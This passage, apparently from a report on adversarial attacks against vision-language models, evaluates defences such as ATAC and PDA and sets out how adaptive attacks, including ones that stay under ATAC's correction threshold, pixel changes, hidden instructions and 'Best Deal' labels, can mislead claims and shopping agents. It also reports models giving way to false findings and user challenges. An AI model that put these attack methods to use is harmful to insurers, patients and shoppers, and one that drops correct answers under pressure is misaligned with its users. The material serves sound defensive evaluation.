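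### Correcting the image when it arrives

Test-time methods try to undo an attack on each image as it comes in. The simplest method makes several flipped or rotated copies of the image, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. An attack depends on exact pixel positions, so flipping or rotating the image should disrupt the attack more than it obscures what the image shows.

Averaging alone gives CLIP little protection. In tests reported in *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), CLIP with averaging had a robust accuracy of only 8.6% across 13 datasets at 4/255. *R-TPT* (2025) favours copies on which the model is confident and adjusts the text prompt for each image. It reached 33.1% in the same tests but took 916 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 3.6 seconds for CLIP alone. The defence in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* alters the image again to push its vector away from where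 the attacker moved it. It reached 19.7% and took 21 seconds per 1,000 images.

Su and Balogh's own method, ATAC, corrects the vector directly:

1. Encode the picture and five copies, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees.
2. Compute the difference between the original's vector and each copy's, and average the differences.
3. Measure how closely the individual differences align with the average. They usually point the same way for an attacked image and scatter for a clean one.
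4. If the alignment exceeds 0.85, shift the picture's vector by seven times the average difference, in the direction meant to undo the attack. Otherwise leave it alone.

Running CLIP with the defence took 18 seconds per 1,000 images, about five times as long as running CLIP alone. Clean accuracy averaged 60.2% with the defence and 62.6% without it. Under a ten-step PGD attack, accuracy with the defence was 80.9%.

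A true robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. Yet on a dataset where the model must name the country in a photograph, ATAC scored 16.5% on clean pictures and 65.6% on attacked ones, so the attack was helping the model. This is probably because PGD uses the correct answer to decide which way to push the image, so a defence that reverses the push is led back to that answer. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) gives much the same explanation for another defence whose accuracy can rise under attack.

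A claimant would have no reason to use an attack that helps the insurer. Ten-step PGD is therefore the wrong attack for testing ATAC, and the 80.9% is not evidence of robustness. ATAC's true robust accuracy is at most 60.2% and may be far lower. Su and Balogh acknowledge that ATAC exploits a flaw in untargeted attacks. They say it still beats other test-time defences when the attack lacks this flaw, and that it keeps "nontrivial robustness" against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence.

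Other research suggests caution about this family. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) finds that existing training-free defences get much worse as attacks get stronger, and *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports limited robustness for the counterattack method under 100-step PGD. Many of these methods use a threshold to decide when to intervene. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), a low threshold protected clean accuracy but reduced robustness, and raising it too far did the reverse.

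### Asking several questions and combining the answers

An insurer that uses a closed model can't replace its encoder or correct its vectors, but it can change the questions. Xu, Luo and Liu, in *PDA*, wrap the model in a procedure that needs only its answers:

1. A language model that never sees the image rewrites the question in five ways.
2. It splits each version into three simple questions. For the insurer, these might be whether the bumper is cracked, whether any metal behind it is visible, and whether that metal looks bent.
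3. The VLM answers all 15 questions about the image.
4. The language model combines each set of three answers into one, and the majority of the five results becomes the final answer.

On VQA v2, the PDA defence raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy under PGD attack from 44.5% to 75.4%, at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Accuracy on clean inputs rose slightly, from 86.2% to 87.1%. In a timing test on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, PDA increased the time per answer from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds. A faster version, which only rewords the question and takes a vote, needed 5.5 seconds but protected LLaVA much less on VQA v2.

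Voting can't account for most of the gain. If each of five yes/no answers had an independent 44.5% chance of being right, the majority would be right only about 40% of the time. The model must have answered the reworded questions more accurately than the original, probably because the attacker had computed the image for the original wording. An attacker who expects several wordings can prepare for them, or can attack the encoder, which processes the image before the question has any effect.

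The attack in the PDA tests also seems to have been weak. It left the undefended model with 44.5% accuracy, while Schlarmann and colleagues' ensemble attack left the same model with 2.9% at the same budget. Xu and colleagues measured 70.3% for FARE, about twice the 34.9% in Liu and colleagues' table. Scoring explains some of this gap, since FARE's clean accuracy was also higher in the PDA tests, but the gap is so large that PDA's 75.4% can't be compared with AdPO's 52.3%.

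Randomly altering the image before asking a single question takes much less computation than PDA. In the PDA tests, it raised accuracy to 70% on its own and to 80% when combined with PDA.

Xu and colleagues tested closed models on attack images computed on LLaVA. PDA raised accuracy on these images from 81% to 90% for GPT-5, from 82% to 88% for Claude and from 76% to 86% for Gemini. Some of the gain may be unrelated to the attacks, because asking simpler questions can also help on clean images. On a set of generated pictures of objects, PDA raised LLaVA's clean accuracy from 62.5% to 75.8%. The insurer should therefore also run PDA on unaltered photographs, and count as protection only the amount by which the gain under attack exceeds the gain on those photographs.

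### What an adaptive test must include

Test results for ATAC can depend heavily on whether the attacker knows its threshold. An attacker who does can search for a change that makes the answer wrong while keeping the alignment below 0.85. ATAC then leaves the vector unchanged, so the model behaves like ordinary CLIP, whose accuracy under the standard attack was 0.1%. Meeting both conditions is harder than just making the answer wrong, so the attack may fail on some images, but only an adaptive test can measure how many.

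Such a test should do the following:

- Give the attacker the whole defence, including its thresholds and the prompts it uses to reword questions.
- Run the attack through every step of the defence, and replace any step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation.
- If the defence makes random choices, average the gradient over many of them at each step, then score the image with fresh choices. Researchers call this expectation over transformations.
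- Try different aims, such as a specific wrong answer, failure to trigger the correction, or damage to the image vectors themselves.
- Count an answer as robust only if it survives every attack, including no change at all.
- Add steps and enlarge the budget until accuracy stops falling or reaches the level expected without an image.

Xu and colleagues ran a test of this kind on PDA. At each step, the attacker averaged over rewordings, over ways of splitting the question, or over both. Accuracy on VQA v2 was 75% under plain PGD and fell to 72% when the attacker averaged over rewordings, 70% over splits and 74% over both. Averaging over both matches the real defence most closely, so it should have lowered accuracy the most, but it lowered it the least. The search probably used too few samples or steps, so 70% is better read as an upper limit on robust accuracy than as an estimate.

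| Method | Clean accuracy (undefended) | Reported robust accuracy | Added computation | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdPO, VQA v2 | 73.6% (74.5%) | 52.3% at 2/255 | Retraining the encoder | No separate test |
| R-Adapt+, 16 datasets | 67.0% (69.8%) | 53.5% at 4/255 | Training on 2,000 images | No separate test |
| ATAC, 13 datasets | 60.2% (62.6%) | 80.9% at 4/255, but 60.2% at most | About 5 times as long per image | Yes, with "nontrivial" robustness claimed |
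| PDA, VQA v2 | 87.1% (86.2%) | 70% at 2/255 | About 3.4 times as long per answer | Yes, but probably too weak |

The lack of a separate test matters least for AdPO, because its defence consists entirely of the encoder's new parameters, which a white-box attack on the finished model already targets. R-Adapt+ is similar, since PGD can compute gradients through a blur and a fixed pattern, but its odd ranking of PGD and Auto-PGD still justifies attacking it with more steps and more starting points. All four headline results concern small pixel changes, so the insurer would have to run separate tests for a written note on the bumper and for any simple filter it uses against transferred attacks.

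### Choosing between an accurate model and a robust one

Suppose the insurer has narrowed its choice to two models. Model A has 95% clean accuracy and 30% robust accuracy, and model B has 88% and 65%. If a share q of photographs comes from attackers, the expected-error formula gives

- model A: 0.05(1 − q) + 0.70q = 0.05 + 0.65q
- model B: 0.12(1 − q) + 0.35q = 0.12 + 0.23q

The two are equal when 0.07 = 0.42q, so B makes fewer errors once more than one photograph in six is attacked. At 1%, A has an error rate of 5.7% and B 12.2%. In general, if A leads by Δc on clean accuracy and B leads by Δr on robust accuracy, the break-even share is

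q* = Δc / (Δc + Δr)

Published defences have much lower break-even shares. AdPO loses 0.9 points of clean accuracy and gains 49.4 points against attacks at 2/255, so its break-even share is 1.8%. But the test used only 500 images, so the true clean loss could easily be larger. If it were 3 points, the break-even share would be 5.7%.

So far, every error costs the same. If an error on an attacked photograph costs k times as much as one on an ordinary photograph, the formula becomes

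q* = Δc / (Δc + kΔr)

A wrongly approved structural repair might cost the insurer ten times as much as a typical mistake on an honest claim, in which case B is the better choice once about 2% of photographs are attacked. But errors on honest claims could cost more than those from fraud, because someone may drive an unsafe car if the model calls a bent frame cosmetic. If they cost five times as much on average, A remains the better choice until half the photographs are attacked.

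An insurer can also weight each photograph by what an error on it would cost. The two models then always break even when the attacked photographs account for one sixth of the total money at stake. Attackers concentrate on expensive claims, so 2% of the photographs can easily account for that share. An insurer that counts only photographs would choose A when B is cheaper.

The attack share also depends on which model the insurer picks. Suppose 1% of photographs are attacked today and k is 10. If one ordinary error costs 1, A costs 0.12 per photograph and B costs 0.15, so A looks better. If claimants then discover that A is easy to fool and the share rises to 5%, A's cost rises to 0.40. B would cost 0.29 even with as many attacks.

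Attackers who can choose among photographs also weaken B's advantage. A claimant with a copy of the model could alter three pictures of the same dent and upload whichever one works. If the results were independent, the chance of at least one error would rise from 70% to 97% with A and from 35% to 73% with B. The break-even share would rise from 17% to 22%, assuming equal costs. The insurer should therefore calculate the cost of each model for several attack shares and several levels of attacker effort, and prefer the one whose cost is acceptable in all the plausible cases. Sending doubtful photographs to staff would also change the costs.

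## Deciding how far users may rely on the advice

Sending photographs to staff reduces the insurer's losses only if staff notice when the model is wrong. Clean and robust accuracy can't measure this, because both describe only the model's output. To find out how often people catch errors, researchers have deliberately given them wrong advice.

### Experts and wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

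| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cautions that the AI system was simulated, so these figures can't be applied directly to practice. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, and people might catch rarer errors more or less often.

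Later studies used real advice from VLMs. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists repeated it in 25% to 31% of cases if they saw only the diagnosis, and in 30% if they also saw the reasoning. Those who saw the list gave its first entry in 63% to 80% of cases.

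The radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those without help. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned (80% against 75%). The reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for this difference. But when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

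Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* that primary care physicians resist wrong advice. They asked 153 physicians to diagnose skin diseases from photographs with predictions from an image classifier, and wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy. However, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician could switch from one wrong diagnosis to the classifier's wrong diagnosis without changing the score. Medical students deferred to the advice more often than the physicians did on the same task, which is better evidence that expertise helps.

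The most reassuring result comes from a crossover trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Pathologists saw 5,264 predictions, of which 120 were wrong, and adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in only 12 observations. That is 10% of the wrong predictions, although the pathologists may have misdiagnosed some of the other cases even without the model. Total harm was small mainly because the model was wrong only 2.3% of the time, and a successful attacker could raise that rate.

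### Lay users and fluent explanations

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical training whether skin images showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 images, and the classifier classified 10 of them correctly. For some participants, the VLM GPT-4V explained the classifier's answer. The table shows how the advice changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

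| What participants saw | Advice right | Advice wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Prediction with GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations helped overall because the advice was usually right. If the advice is right in a share a of cases, its effect on accuracy is

- without an explanation: 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)
- with an explanation: 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a)

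Both kinds of advice make people less accurate once a falls below about 61% to 63%. If a were 35%, the insurer's robust accuracy, the advice would lower people's accuracy by 6.5 points without an explanation and 9.0 points with one. This assumes that people respond to attacked images as they did to the classifier's ordinary mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the insurer's problem. The researchers asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, using photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1. The participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none were professionals. The researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the model's separate conclusions from the photographs and from the specifications.

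| What participants saw | Wrong advice overridden | Right advice overridden | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 44% | 32% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 36% | 28% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 40% | 28% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, all explained | 35% | 23% | 66.9% |

Every group was less accurate than the advice alone. Showing the separate advice made people follow the model more, whether it was right or wrong. The increase came from listings where the two separate answers agreed, although the researchers had chosen the listings so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. When the answers disagreed, people's decisions didn't change.

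In the car study, explanations alone had no detectable effect on how often people overrode wrong advice, unlike in the skin study. The difference could come from the task, the wording of the explanations, or chance, since the car study's uncertainty range includes a moderate effect. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and Liao, 2025) found in a study of 308 participants that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers to text questions. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations were inconsistent. It is less clear whether these findings hold for images.

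None of these studies used images altered to fool the model, so they don't show how often people would catch the errors such images cause. People might catch them more often than the model's ordinary errors, because those often fall on images that are hard for people too, while a small pixel change can make the model fail on an obvious dent. But a claimant could alter a photo of a borderline dent, where a wrong answer looks plausible.

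### Adding the reviewer to the formula

Let m be the share of photographs that the model gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils. If a share q of photographs comes from attackers, m is the expected error from the earlier formula, and

error after review = m(1 − c) + (1 − m)s

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more answers than they spoil, that is, if mc is greater than (1 − m)s. In the first group in the car study, 25% of answers were wrong before review (m), and reviewers corrected 44% of the wrong answers (c) but spoiled 32% of the right ones (s). They therefore corrected 11% of all answers and spoiled 24%, which raised the error rate from 25% to 38% and matches the group's accuracy of 61.8%.

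Reviewers may catch ordinary errors and attacks at different rates, c₀ and c₁. The formula then becomes

error after review = (1 − q)(1 − clean accuracy)(1 − c₀) + q(1 − robust accuracy)(1 − c₁) + (1 − m)s

The insurer's model has 92% clean accuracy and 35% robust accuracy. Suppose assessors who see only its repair category correct 60% of its errors and wrongly overturn 5% of its right answers. Adding a fluent explanation makes them trust the model more, so they correct only 40% of its errors and overturn 2% of its right answers. In a third arrangement, assessors see the original photograph and record their own category before they see the advice. They still correct 60% of ordinary errors and overturn 5% of right answers, but they now correct 80% of errors caused by attacks.

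| Arrangement | Error, no attacks | Error, 10% attacked | Error, 30% attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 8.0% | 13.7% | 25.1% |
| Reviewer sees the category only | 7.8% | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Reviewer also sees a fluent explanation | 6.6% | 9.9% | 16.6% |
| Reviewer judges the original photograph first | 7.8% | 8.5% | 9.9% |

With no attacks, the explanation is the best choice in this example because it stops assessors from changing right answers to wrong ones. At a 10% attack rate it no longer helps, and at 30% it adds almost three percentage points of error compared with showing the category alone. An insurer that tested its explanations only on honest claims would not see this effect and would probably keep them.

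The 80% is an assumption, and the evidence that judging first helps is mixed. In the skin study, showing physicians the advice and a GPT-4V explanation first raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu describes this deference as particularly strong. But the order did not detectably change final accuracy across all cases. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which early suggestions improved physicians' diagnoses and late ones barely did. Judging first may therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to use less of the good advice.

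The insurer can measure c and s by mixing photographs with known answers into its assessors' normal work and deliberately giving wrong advice on some of them. Someone must correct any remaining errors in these cases before they affect a customer. If assessors correct 60 of 100 wrong answers, the 95% interval for c runs from about 50% to 70%. The share of wrong advice should be close to the share the insurer expects in use, since people who see an error every few minutes may be more alert than people who see one a week.

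### Asking again, adding views and challenging the answer

The advice in these studies was fixed, but users of a chat system can ask follow-up questions. Rewording a question, as the PDA defence does, helps if an attack depends on the question's exact wording. It helps much less if the attack has changed how the model represents the picture, which may be why extra reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4 from the caption attack.

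Ten matching answers about one altered photograph all depend on the same image, so they are not ten independent pieces of evidence. If the attack works however the question is worded, the model can give the same wrong answer every time, and the user may become more confident in it. A second photograph adds independent evidence only if the attacker doesn't control it. Three photographs uploaded by the same claimant from different angles could all carry the same attack, so the insurer would do better to have an assessor or an independent garage take the extra picture.

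A model may also give way when a user challenges its answer. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) tested agents that had stated a position and then received a false finding. Their deference depended on the finding's supposed source. This was a pilot, and the researchers concede that their comparison of sources was less clean than an earlier one with human readers. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that accompanying medical information also distorts models' decisions.

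A tester should challenge right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose the insurer's model gets 92 of 100 photographs right, and the tester replies to each answer, "Are you sure? I think it's a different category." If the model corrects 6 of its 8 errors but abandons 20 of its right answers, its accuracy falls from 92% to 78%. A tester who challenged only the errors would report that the model corrects 75% of them and would miss the fall in accuracy. The insurer should also test whether a claimant who can chat with the model can get it to change its answer to "structural".

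### Controls and how each fails

The insurer can add checks before, during and after the model's decision.

| Control | How to apply it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming that the image arrived | Software checks the file and counts the images sent to the model | The file can arrive but show the wrong car |
| Quality check | Reject dark, blurred or badly framed photographs | An attacked photograph can be perfectly sharp |
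| Abstention threshold | Send answers with low confidence to staff | The model can be confidently wrong |
| Image provenance | Require a signed record of which device took the photograph and when | A genuine photograph can contain a printed sticker or a false note |
| Second reader | Have another person or model judge the photograph | Both readers can make the same mistake |
| Limit on automatic action | Require staff to approve payments above a set amount | An attacker can submit many claims just below the limit |
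| Retesting after updates | Repeat the tests for each new version | The provider may change the model without notice, or the old attacks may no longer be the strongest |

Software has to confirm that the image arrived, because a VLM may describe an image it was not given. It should also save the image exactly as the model received it, since resizing or compression could have removed the damage.

A quality check needs to cover what the picture shows as well as how sharp it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. With only five patients, the exact range means little, but the operators' choice of view clearly mattered. A driver who photographs a dent from the wrong side could similarly mislead the insurer's model,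 even with a sharp picture.

Having a model abstain below a confidence threshold works only if its confidence tracks its accuracy. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) asked three low- to mid-priced models to rate their own confidence. The ratings were so poorly calibrated that the researchers advise against using them as thresholds in a clinic. Probabilities calculated from the model's outputs may work better, but an attack can change those too. The insurer should choose its threshold using both ordinary and attacked photographs. It should report the error rate among answers above the threshold and the share of answers sent to staff.

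When assessors check an answer, their independence matters more than their number. If two assessors each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If the second sees that the first has approved the answer and therefore catches only 20% of the remaining errors, the total is 68%. A second model adds less if the same attack works on it, and the August 2026 caption attack worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026), which compares rule-based checks with checks by language models, cites research showing that language models recognise and favour their own output. A fixed rule, such as rejecting a claim for a bent frame when the repair invoice lists only paint, is less flexible but doesn't use the picture, so an attack on the picture can't affect it.

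The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's answer and the final decision. With these, an insurer can count how often advice turned a right decision wrong and how often it corrected a wrong one. The correct answer has to come from a separate source, such as the garage's inspection. Otherwise, the insurer will only learn how often its assessors agree with the model.

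### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an answer and stop the system. Article 15 requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and their instructions for use must state the accuracy. Its cybersecurity rules also require measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make the model err, including adversarial examples.

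Neither article sets a minimum for robust accuracy or for the share of errors a reviewer must catch. A provider could therefore run every test described here and still have to argue that its results are "appropriate".

The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law now in force had postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but doesn't mention car repairs, so the insurer's damage sorter is probably not high-risk. An ordinary shopping agent probably isn't either. Software that helps diagnose patients will often be high-risk, if medical device law requires an outside body to assess it.

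In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision-support software the FDA does not count as a device. FDA slides say the agency published this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. To be excluded, software must meet all four criteria in a 2016 law, and the first is that it is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image. A VLM offered for reading scans fails this criterion, even if a doctor checks every answer. The researcher Bill Lotter told Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, that anything that analyses images directly is still a device. The new guidance may leave more text-based language models outside the device category.

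The FDA's test depends on intended use, so it is less clear how it applies when a doctor shows a scan to a general chatbot. Whatever the legal status of this use, a hospital that allows it has no approved claim about how well the chatbot reads scans, so it would need its own evidence.

### Whether rare attackers justify the cost

Critics of adversarial testing think that most organisations should spend the money elsewhere. They can point out that no criminals are known to compute pixel changes, while photographs that are blurred or show unusual damage arrive every day, so fixing the errors these cause helps customers immediately. A defence can also lower accuracy on unaltered images, which makes the system less reliable for honest customers in order to guard against an attacker who may never appear.

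Supporters reply that past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. Successful attacks can go unnoticed, and nobody gains by fooling a model until it influences payments. After that, people can reuse and share any attack that works.

The insurer can express the disagreement in money. Suppose it handles 100,000 claims a year, a wrongly approved structural repair costs £3,000, and all errors caused by attacks favour the claimant. If one claim in 1,000 is attacked, the model gets 65 of the 100 attacked claims wrong. Assessors who catch 60% of these errors miss 26, which costs £78,000 a year. If one claim in 10,000 is attacked, the cost is £7,800, which may be less than the price of a good white-box test. But if an attack becomes popular and raises the share to 1%, the cost is £780,000.

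I think the critics are right about organisations whose images come from their own staff through secure systems, and the supporters are right where the person who supplies the image profits from an error. Even there, the insurer can put off testing pixel attacks until the possible loss justifies it. It can also check its estimate of q by inspecting a random sample of cars in person. Even if 1,000 inspections find no attacked photographs, the 95% upper bound on q is about 0.3%, which on the figures above still allows a yearly loss of about £234,000.

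### Three uses and what should block them

The same test result can matter a great deal in one deployment and very little in another.

| | Clinician's second opinion | Claims assessor | Buying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the image | Usually hospital staff | The claimant or a garage | The merchant |
| Who gains from an error | Usually nobody | The claimant or a garage | The merchant |
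| Who checks the answer | A trained clinician | An insurance assessor | Nobody before the purchase |

A hospital considering a model as a second opinion for clinicians should block deployment if the model does little better with scans than without them on questions that need the scan, confidently reads scans that specialists call unreadable, or gives the usual answer for most patients with unusual anatomy. Even if the model passes these tests, the hospital should compare clinicians with and without its advice, on cases where a realistic share of the advice is wrong. If the advice makes clinicians less accurate overall, or makes them miss more of the conditions where a delay is dangerous, the hospital should not deploy the model. Failure under a white-box pixel attack shouldn't block deployment by itself if the hospital controls the scan from the machine to the model. If outside clinics or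 patients can send files, failing tests with hidden instructions or altered scans should also block deployment.

The claims assessor needs stricter tests because claimants choose the photographs. The insurer should block automatic payment if a false note or an instruction produces clearly more "structural" answers than irrelevant words do. It should also block automatic payment if a pixel attack transfers to the model, passes the label check and still works after the insurer's upload software processes the photograph. The model might still be useful as advice, depending on c and s. The insurer should block the advisory use as well if assessors who judge the original photograph first still accept most of the wrong answers, or if their decisions cost more with the advice than without it. A small drop in accuracy on blurred photographs is a weaker reason to stop, because the app can prompt the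 claimant for another.

When an agent buys without review, no one catches its errors, so c and s are both zero and the model's error rate is the final error rate. Merchants also control the product photographs and profit when the agent chooses badly. An agent should not make unsupervised purchases if changing a photograph or adding a "Best Deal" label makes it buy a product that the user's instructions rule out. The 35% to 41% attack success rates in the shopping test are far above any reasonable limit, but even a low rate can produce many bad purchases. An agent that passes 299 attack tests without an error could still fail 1% of the time, or 1,000 times in every 100,000 attacked purchases. Ordinary software can compare the printed prices before payment, and a spending limit and a right to cancel can reduce what each error costs. Without these safeguards, the agent should prepare the basket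 and leave the purchase to the user.
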